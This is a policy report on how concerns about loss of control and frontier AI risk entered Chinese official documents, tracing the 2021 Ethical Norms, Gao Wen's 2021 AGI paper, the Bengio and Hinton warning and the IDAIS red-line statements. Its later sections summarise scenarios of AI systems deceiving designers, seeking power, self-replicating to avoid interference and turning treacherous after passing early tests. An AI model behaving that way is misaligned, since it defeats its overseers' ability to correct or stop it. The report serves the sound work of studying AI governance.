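# How loss-of-control and frontier-risk concerns entered Chinese official documents

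## Chinese official documents and the vocabulary of AI risk

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government steer artificial intelligence through many kinds of official text, from Party decisions and leaders' speeches to ministry rules, technical standards and diplomatic declarations. Since 2021, and in more detail since 2024, some of these texts have included warnings that advanced AI could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dated the first hint of this concern to September 2021, when an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms. China's first binding rules on algorithms followed over the next year or so and dealt with online content.

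Analysts still disagree over whether the newer language reflects conviction or diplomatic positioning, partly because the documents differ greatly in authority and a few of their key words have two or three meanings in English.

### What each kind of text can oblige anyone to do

In China, a document's political authority does not determine its legal force. A Party decision has more political authority than any other document, but regulators cannot fine a company for violating one. The table lists documents roughly from highest to lowest political authority, followed by diplomatic texts, which address foreign audiences.

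| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it can oblige anyone to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision, leader's speech | Central Committee; general secretary | Sets priorities for officials; creates no penalties for companies | Third Plenum decision, 2024 |
| Five-year plan and other state plans | State Council; the legislature approves the five-year plan | Gives ministries and local governments a direction and targets | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
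| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; may set any penalty, including detention | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the cabinet | Binds everyone; may set any penalty short of detention | None for AI in Sheehan's 2023 list |
| Ministry rule ("measures", "provisions") | One or more ministries or agencies | Binds companies within limits set by higher law | Rule on recommendation algorithms, 2021 |
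| Other ministry document ("opinions", "notices", norms) | Ministries and their committees | Guides officials and companies; no penalties | Ethical Norms, 2021 |
| Standard or technical document | Standards committees | Binding only if the standard is mandatory | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 |
| Diplomatic text | Leaders, Foreign Ministry | A political commitment to other states | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 |

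Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places lawmaking under the Party's leadership, so a Party decision can shape every row beneath it. In December 2020, for example, the Central Committee, the Party's leading body of a few hundred officials, issued an outline on building a "rule-of-law-based society". According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), this was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms eight months later and the final version in December 2021. A rule on deepfakes followed in November 2022. Both rules imposed duties on companies, whereas the outline had given a task to officials.

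Chinese law limits the duties and penalties that ministries can create. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds to do so. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a ministry rule can fill in the details of penalties that already exist in higher law. Where no higher law covers the matter, the rule can provide only for warnings, public criticism and fines up to a cap that the State Council sets. Article 16 of the same law bars any other kind of normative document from establishing an administrative penalty, so an ethics committee's document on AI escaping control cannot establish a fine.

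These differences are hard to see in English titles. The Library of Congress (2014) explained that ministries may call their rules "measures" or "provisions" but not "regulations", a title normally used for State Council texts. Sheehan, like many English-language writers, still calls the CAC's rules "regulations". The issuing body is a safer guide than the title, though the Library of Congress (2014) told readers to consider both.

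Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of legislation, classes Chinese notices, decisions and opinions as lacking the force of law, but lecturers at the University of Würzburg teach that people treat such documents as law in practice. Similarly, a standard that the law only encourages can become a condition for entering the market. Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), organisations must apply mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. But the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, pointed out in 2025 that companies must file an AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass the agency's standards before they can legally launch it in China.

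Diplomatic texts do not bind companies. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Sheehan noted that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. The wording of these texts can still enter domestic documents. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, said it wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023.

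### Who writes the texts

Several bodies compete to write Chinese AI policy, and Sheehan (2023) described the ministries as notoriously fractious, each pressing higher levels to adopt its own policies. The CAC led the first wave of rules because its main job is controlling online content. The Ministry of Science and Technology had produced the early plans and ethical principles, but played a smaller role once the rules became specific. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the police ministry co-signed the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Later developments also involved the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency that prepares the five-year plans, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which handles the texts that China presents abroad.

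Sheehan modelled the path from idea to rule as a funnel with four layers. An event, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue over solutions in what Sheehan called the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy turns some of those solutions into text. The layers overlap, and proposals move back and forth between them. When Sheehan wrote in 2023, most of the activity on AI rules had taken place in the last two layers.

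The CAC coordinated that last stage. It brought its issues to the Central Committee and, after approval, drafted the rules, often with experts from think tanks that answer to rival ministries. It then invited other ministries to co-sign, which gave them a stake in enforcement. Outsiders could also influence the wording. The technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it in the title of the 2022 rule. A phrase in a Chinese official text may therefore have started with a company or a professor.

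Academics have more regular access. They fill government advisory bodies, including the expert committee behind the 2021 norms. Its chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, is a prominent scholar of technology policy. Think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which the industry ministry supervises, supply drafts and foreign comparisons. Engineers and companies take part through standards committees. According to the China Media Project, ten of the 17 companies that signed a voluntary AI safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to a CAC standard on generative AI published in March 2025.

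A few scientists speak to the leadership directly. The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, holds regular study sessions at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the sessions last two hours and cover a subject the general secretary considers a priority. Gao Wen of Peking University, who sat on a government advisory committee for AI, lectured at the first session on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second in April 2025. The legislature has its own lecture series. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a lecture to its Standing Committee on the development and social impact of AI.

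It is harder to establish what officials take from such lectures. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that outsiders have to infer whether scientists' warnings reach the top leaders. He said in the same interview that in 2023 he had found little sign that Xi was involved in the details of AI rules. A year later, he thought the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct role because they had come to see AI as a matter of national power.

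### Three ambiguous words

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in food safety, and "security", as in national security. In AI policy, its meaning ranges from preventing a catastrophe to preventing a politically embarrassing answer. The CAC standard of March 2025 lists 31 "main *anquan* risks" that developers of generative AI must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Sheehan told Colville that Party officials used to use AI *anquan* mostly to mean ideological security, political stability and control of content. Over the preceding year, he had seen them use the term in a sense closer to the Western one, which includes catastrophic risk. Both uses remain current, so the word alone is weak evidence of which one is meant.

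"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) does not specify who controls what. It can describe a technology that China controls because no foreign supplier can cut it off, usually in the compound *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". It can also describe a machine that obeys its operator. A related sense of control is the Party's management of public opinion, which Xi discussed at a Politburo session on the internet in November 2025. American translators who summarized the state news agency Xinhua's account of the session, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, judged that Xi saw AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

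*Shikong* (失控), "to lose control" or "to be out of control", is an everyday word that Chinese speakers use for a skidding car, an epidemic or a crowd. When an official applies it to AI, it may mean that the system no longer follows human commands, or that the technology is spreading through society faster than regulators can manage. The remedy in the next clause often shows which is meant. A demand that people be able to override or shut down the system points to the first meaning, while a call for firmer supervision of platforms or help for displaced workers points to the second.

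Translation can change how English readers understand the same Chinese phrase. At the April 2025 study session, Xi called on officials to "ensure" that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控), a standing Party formula he had also used at the 2018 session. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) renders the 2018 wording as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* renders the 2025 wording as "safety, reliability, and controllability". To an English reader, "secure" suggests a state protecting a strategic technology, while "safety" suggests engineers preventing a machine from doing harm.

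The surrounding text partly clarifies what the formula means. In 2018 it directly followed a call to safeguard the people's interests and national security, and Sheehan (2024) read the Party's use of it in those years as a matter of sovereign control over AI, with little bearing on whether the systems were technically safe. In 2025 it followed a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Earlier in the 2025 speech, Xi had used *zizhu kekong* for chips and basic software, a phrase that the editor of DigiChina's *Forum* glossed as freedom from problematic foreign dependence. Since Xi had already addressed foreign dependence separately, the closing formula more naturally refers to dangers from AI itself.

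He did not say which dangers he meant. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, wrote in the same forum that frontier risks were plausibly on the agenda, though nobody had confirmed it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by what the official account left out, including any mention of large language models or artificial general intelligence. "Safe" is probably the better translation for 2025, but it does not justify reading extinction risk into the sentence.

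### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk means the large-scale harm that could come from them. The main examples are help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Researchers do not all define it the same way. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions from AI and from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed three levels: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen presents a frontier risk without any loss of control, since the model is doing what its user asked. A chatbot that repeats a banned political slogan presents neither, although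 the CAC counts the slogan as an *anquan* problem. Sheehan similarly placed deepfakes under ordinary content compliance.

### Four questions for each text

Interpreting a statement about AI risk in a Chinese official document requires knowing four things, the first of which is who drafted it. Sheehan (2024) cautioned that the 2021 norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership, even if their wording resembled that of AI safety researchers.

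In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced Xi's 2025 description of AI as a public good for humanity to statements by international scientists, including one that Chinese and foreign researchers issued in Venice in 2024. The phrase could also have come from Chinese diplomacy, since Xi had already promised in 2020 to make Chinese Covid-19 vaccines a global public good.

A text's binding force depends on its rank among official documents and on whether a regulator has tied it to something companies need, such as permission to launch a model.

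The last question is whom the drafters were addressing. DigiChina's editors noted in 2018 that official media often publish considerably less in English than in Chinese about such sessions. TC260, however, supplied an English text of its Framework and named governments and international organisations among those whose efforts it hoped to coordinate, although it has no authority over them.

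## The 2021 Ethical Norms and the phrase "always under human control"

On 25 September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. One of its 25 short articles states that AI must remain "always under human control". Xi repeated this demand in nearly the same words in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan argued that this made it a principle of the top leadership. But in 2021 the committee may have meant something more ordinary than preventing AI from escaping its developers' control.

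### The six norms

The Ministry of Science and Technology's notice (2021) carried the full Chinese text a day after the norms were published. According to the notice, the committee researched the subject, wrote a draft and asked for comments, taking account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The ministry named no individual drafters. The notice does not mention extreme AI risks, though Xue Lan, the committee's chair, co-wrote a warning about them two years later.

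Article 3 sets out six norms for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI:

- Advance human welfare, which includes putting the public interest first and respecting human rights.
- Promote fairness and justice, for example by offering alternatives to vulnerable people who cannot use an AI service.
- Protect privacy and security, above all by handling personal information lawfully and with consent.
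- Ensure controllability and trustworthiness.
- Strengthen accountability, with humans bearing the final responsibility.
- Improve ethical literacy, which includes neither understating nor exaggerating the risks.

The norm on controllability first guarantees that people keep full power to make their own decisions. They may accept or refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. The norm ends with the phrase "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the source of this English wording and a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translates the phrase as a separate sentence. In Chinese it is the last clause of one long sentence and reads more like a conclusion drawn from the rights before it.

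Several other articles concern control. Under Article 12, developers should make AI more controllable, transparent, explainable and reliable. Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way to opt out, and under Article 17 they should prepare for emergencies, guard against system failures and be ready to help others intervene in a system lawfully. Article 8 calls for monitoring, assessment and early warning of potential risks, which is broad enough to cover an AI that resists correction. But none of the 25 articles mentions such an AI, artificial general intelligence, self-improving systems or help with weapons.

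The Norms took effect on publication. The committee kept the right to interpret them and invited companies, universities and government departments to write more specific rules of their own. CSET noted that the Norms set no penalties. A few months earlier, the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, had described this kind of document in a co-written paper. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021) called ethical norms soft measures without the coercive power of the state behind them.

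Journalists who covered the release did not treat it as a warning about losing control of AI. The *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* emphasised users' rights and Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Verdict, a technology news site, summarised the Norms as being about user autonomy and privacy.

### Control in the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles

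The committee presented the Norms as a way to carry out the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and to add detail to its own Governance Principles of 2019. "Control" appears in both earlier texts, but in other senses.

The main purpose of the State Council's 2017 AI plan was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan lists "autonomous control" (自主操控 in the State Council's Chinese text (2017)) among the new features of AI, so its first mention of control describes something machines were learning to do. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan then warns that AI may disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations, and calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Here control means directing how the technology develops, and the implied controller is the state. The plan also sets a target for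 China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025.

A later phrase in the plan sounds closer to loss of control. The planners promised to study "robot alienation and safety supervision" as a problem common to all countries. Readers of the online forum LessWrong puzzled over this passage in a discussion of *China's Plan to Lead in AI*. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), joins the characters for "different" and "transform", and usually refers to Marx's theory. Here it could mean robots that develop aims different from people's, but the passage does not define the term.

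Speakers and think tanks close to the government mentioned the fear of dangerous AI in these years without adopting it. In his 2018 lecture to the legislature's Standing Committee, Tan listed "loss of control over security" first among social problems that also included loss of privacy and of moral standards. He attributed the belief that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons to a "devil camp", and told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in a white paper on AI security, which DigiChina translated in 2019.

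The office in charge of the 2017 plan had set up the expert committee, whose main task for 2019 was to draft the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee settled on eight principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. The preamble repeats the Party's formula that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, again without stating who should control it.

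In 2021 the committee answered that question with "humans". It also separated safety and controllability, which had been paired in 2019. Safety (*anquan*) moved to the norm on privacy, where it mostly concerns personal data, and controllability now appeared alongside trustworthiness.

### Gao Wen's paper on artificial general intelligence

A Chinese paper published on 1 June 2021, less than four months before the Norms, discussed loss of control much more explicitly. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021) examined what could happen if one system mastered the many kinds of intelligent behaviour that now require separate systems. Gao was the last of its seven authors. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, paid for the work through a project on AI security and *zizhu kekong*,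 or independence from foreign suppliers.

The authors reasoned that even if people could control an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at first, it could write the rules for its own further development, possibly more efficiently than its makers. Each improvement would help it make the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and its abilities would eventually go far beyond human understanding. The critical point, in their view, would come when a computer can design intelligence independently.

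The paper compared the relationship between people and an AGI to that between a principal and an agent, such as a client and their lawyer. It argued that people could not infer an AGI's later reliability from its good behaviour in early tests, because the AGI could choose its strategy after analysing its own situation. The paper borrowed the term "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the stage at which a machine that used to obey may stop doing so. It concluded that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, in which its abilities grow extremely fast, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

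"Default" here means the outcome if nobody takes precautions, and most of the paper is about precautions. It recommends that, during research, developers make models easier to interpret, restrict a system's actions with explicit rules, monitor the system, and interrupt it from outside when it departs from human values. They should also standardise model design, training, data and security guarantees. Before a system surpasses people, its makers should choose its motivations and try to give it human values. The paper also recommends international cooperation and more training for specialists.

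They acknowledged that this would be hard, since a complete set of rules for every situation seemed impossible to get right the first time. A machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, and a system that starts with acceptable motives might lose them as its abilities grow.

The paper tied the danger closely to machine consciousness, although a system could improve itself or pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. It called for AGI that would serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, yet it also proposed a "controlled intelligence explosion", which is hard to imagine without a system that learns by itself. Much of the reasoning follows Bostrom, and Sheehan noted that researchers elsewhere had long made and disputed similar claims.

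Sheehan considered the paper notable mainly because of Gao's position. Gao advised the government and directed a major AI laboratory, and as of August 2024 he was the only scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI. But he gave that lecture almost three years before the paper came out, so it is evidence that he had access to the leaders, not that he discussed an intelligence explosion with them. Sheehan also reported that Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

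Few Chinese researchers were working on the subject. Gao and his co-authors wrote that academics and companies in China paid more attention to developing AI than to securing AGI. A year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Research*, Wang Yanyu (2020), who worked at an institute for the history of science, had listed strong AI among the major future risks. Wang argued that ethical constraints and company self-regulation would struggle to contain it, and urged scholars to build a field that barely existed.

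### Did the paper influence the Norms?

The timing of the control clause fits Sheehan's view that it was a first hint of concern about frontier AI. So does the wording, since keeping AI under human control is a central aim of AI safety research. The Chinese text also supports him, because the norm on controllability refers to *renlei* (人类), humankind, whereas Article 16 refers to *yonghu* (用户), users. A right to close an app does not require all AI to stay under humankind's control "always", so the drafters may have been thinking beyond consumer protection.

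Other evidence favours the more modest reading. The committee cited the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles as its basis, but no research paper. The rights that lead up to the phrase all concern people's freedom to decide for themselves, which is also a common theme in AI ethics outside China. In 2019, for example, a European Commission expert group listed "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

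Gao's paper on ethics supervision, in the same journal issue as the one on AGI, is closer to the Norms. Liu Lu and colleagues covered privacy, deepfakes, biased algorithms and legal responsibility, and discussed the European guidelines. They treated control as a person's ability to take over from the machine, and their examples were drivers who trusted oversold driver-assistance systems and an airliner that crashed after its faulty flight computer kept the pilots from regaining control.

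The Norms also do not address the central problem in the AGI paper. The committee gave people the right to halt any AI system, but that right is useful only if the system can be halted. Gao and his co-authors feared a system so capable that people could no longer count on it to obey, and the committee set no test, technical requirement or limit on development for that case. The clause on human control is compatible with a fear of losing control to advanced AI, but on this evidence it is better read as a principle of human autonomy.

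### What regulators made binding

Binding rules of the period dealt with other dangers. Eight days before the Norms appeared, the CAC and eight other bodies, including the science ministry, issued general guidance on regulating online algorithms. That December, the CAC completed its rule on recommendation algorithms. Sheehan (2023) traced the rule to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms decided what their users read. The rule required platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to adjust their lists of popular topics by hand to reflect government priorities. It also protected delivery workers from algorithms that set dangerous schedules.

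Users gained a legal right to turn off algorithmic recommendations, which is close to the Norms' right to refuse an AI service. The committee probably had little influence on this, since the CAC had published its draft a month before the Norms.

The CAC completed the 2022 rule on deepfakes five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule required labels on synthetic content and real-name registration for users, and told companies to "adhere to the correct political direction". Under both rules, companies had to assess the *anquan* of their algorithms. According to Sheehan, the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had to check whether people could still correct or stop a system.

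The ethics documents had a slower effect. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, which Sheehan noted named AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. Draft measures on AI ethics reviews followed, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Under the draft, companies and universities that create AI systems must set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. The reviewers must confirm that a system does not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Party.

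The Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* reported in *Technology Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the draft's criteria included "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). The committee had placed its control clause under the same heading four years earlier. The newspaper explained the technical criteria in terms of sound design, robustness and continuous monitoring. The industry ministry and other departments issued the final measures on a trial basis in April 2026.

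## Scientists' warnings and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

When Gao Wen and his co-authors wrote about an intelligence explosion in 2021, few Chinese researchers worked on the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year some of the country's best-known computer scientists had put their names to warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Several of them led state-backed laboratories, and Xue Lan, a co-author of one warning, chaired the committee behind the 2021 Norms. The language of AI safety most likely reached Chinese officials through these scientists. There is good evidence that officials met them, but little evidence that the meetings changed any official text.

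### What the scientists said

In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit laboratory, held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, where leading Chinese computer scientists spoke with Western colleagues. According to Sheehan, Chinese discussion of the subject grew quickly over a six-month period that included the forum. BAAI head Huang Tiejun, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and, most importantly in Sheehan's view, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University were among those who spoke publicly about the dangers during those months.

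Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, during three decades at American universities. He returned to China in 2004 and created a highly selective programme at Tsinghua whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. By June 2025 he was calling for attention to "existential risks" and warning that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. The memo collects statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate, so it leaves out the sceptics.

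Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, has mostly focused on investment in safety. In 2023 he called it "crucial" for governments and AI companies to spend heavily on safety research and engineering for frontier AI.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, has made some of the starkest public statements. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the largest AI experiments. He then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. In a 2024 interview he said such a system might see people the way people see ants.

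Huang Tiejun had thought about the subject for longer. According to the Logogram newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote in 2015 that machines could match or surpass the human brain, and hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people. He was one of Gao's co-authors in 2021 and signed the 2023 pause letter. By mid-2025 he preferred speeding up defences to slowing AI down, comparing defences to shields and AI to spears. The essay notes that BAAI had not been a major producer of safety research, despite Huang's concern.

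Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that AI capability and safety should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024, he and Yao both argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But Logogram's author found his wider plan for safe AGI closer to a list of research areas than a method, and saw little difference between how his "SafeWork" model and ordinary frontier models were trained.

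Other senior scientists saw less urgency, or a different danger. Gao Wen said at the same 2024 conference that AGI was distant, which is consistent with his 2021 paper, since that paper described the consequences of AGI without assuming it was close. Huang, too, has consistently expected AGI only around 2045.

In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He worried about deepfake fraud and about neural networks that engineers could not reliably direct, and said that "we have already lost control" of machines while their intelligence was still rudimentary. He was describing an existing engineering fault rather than a future system that resists correction, though he has since also called for restrictions on machines more intelligent than people. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security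 products, so he has a commercial reason to stress engineering faults.

### "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

The most detailed statement of the scientists' case was *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues first noted that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and that technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability, so they argued that governments must take seriously the possibility of systems that outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

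"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" then explained how control could fail without any malicious intent. Developers train a system with a reward signal that rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a harmful goal in a new situation. A capable system with such a goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. Companies, governments and armies might also give it important roles to gain efficiency. The worst case would be an irreversible loss of control and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

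Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development.

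They acknowledged that nobody knew how long the missing capabilities would take to develop, or whether technical work could solve the safety problems in time. The paper is a warning and a programme of action from eminent people, and it reports no new experiments.

The paper had 25 authors, according to the University of Oxford (2024). Four were Chinese scholars: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, whom the university listed among legal scholars and social scientists. Xue directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and Yao chairs its academic committee.

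Tsinghua also published the paper with a Chinese translation. The translators kept the warnings about extinction and irreversible loss of control, but left out the demands that regulators require whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They also changed the call for governments to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems to a call to "manage" it (管理). These changes could as easily be due to carelessness as to caution, but a Chinese official who read only the translation would have seen a milder version of the proposals.

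### The five dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and foreign scientists together to agree on a joint statement. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) convened the first meeting. The table draws on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and accounts of the first and fifth meetings.

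| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and shutdown of frontier models |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
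| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The organisers released the first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four held posts in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI.

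The signatories wrote that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that AI could pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to order independent audits. They said operators should immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed a "red line", but had not yet specified what the red lines should be. They also repeated the call for a third of research spending to go to safety.

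### The Beijing red lines

In Beijing the group answered that question. About half of its 25 signatories were Chinese, and they now included company executives such as Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Xue Lan signed, as did Huang Tiejun and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

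- Autonomous replication or improvement: AI systems should be unable to copy or upgrade themselves unless people expressly approve and help. The line also covers building new systems that are at least as capable.
- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
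- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The prohibitions on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. To enforce them, a regulator would have to establish that a model lacks these abilities. Bengio and colleagues warned that this is difficult because tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out. The IDAIS signatories therefore said developers should show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not violate the prohibitions.

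Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave much room for dispute. The signatories set no thresholds but asked for methods to define and measure the lines before any system came close to crossing them. They also proposed national registration of large training runs and an international audit of each country's rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

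### From general AI to immediate misuse

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, proposes a "safety assurance framework" that would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those listed in Beijing. An international body would coordinate these authorities and could later set verification standards. The signatories also wanted agreements on emergency preparedness and more funding for research on verifying safety claims.

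New signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic. In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai found the proposals extensive but the description of the risks "relatively vague". The headline went further than the signatories, who had written that many experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence imminently, not that control might fail at any moment.

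At the Shanghai meeting, the signatories went beyond predictions and wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to keep them safe and under control. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after release, and the international community to agree on verifiable red lines. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design, in place of safeguards added later. The Chinese title of the statement calls for ensuring the "alignment and human control" (对齐与人类控制) of advanced AI. According to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, more than 20 experts signed, including Geoffrey Hinton.

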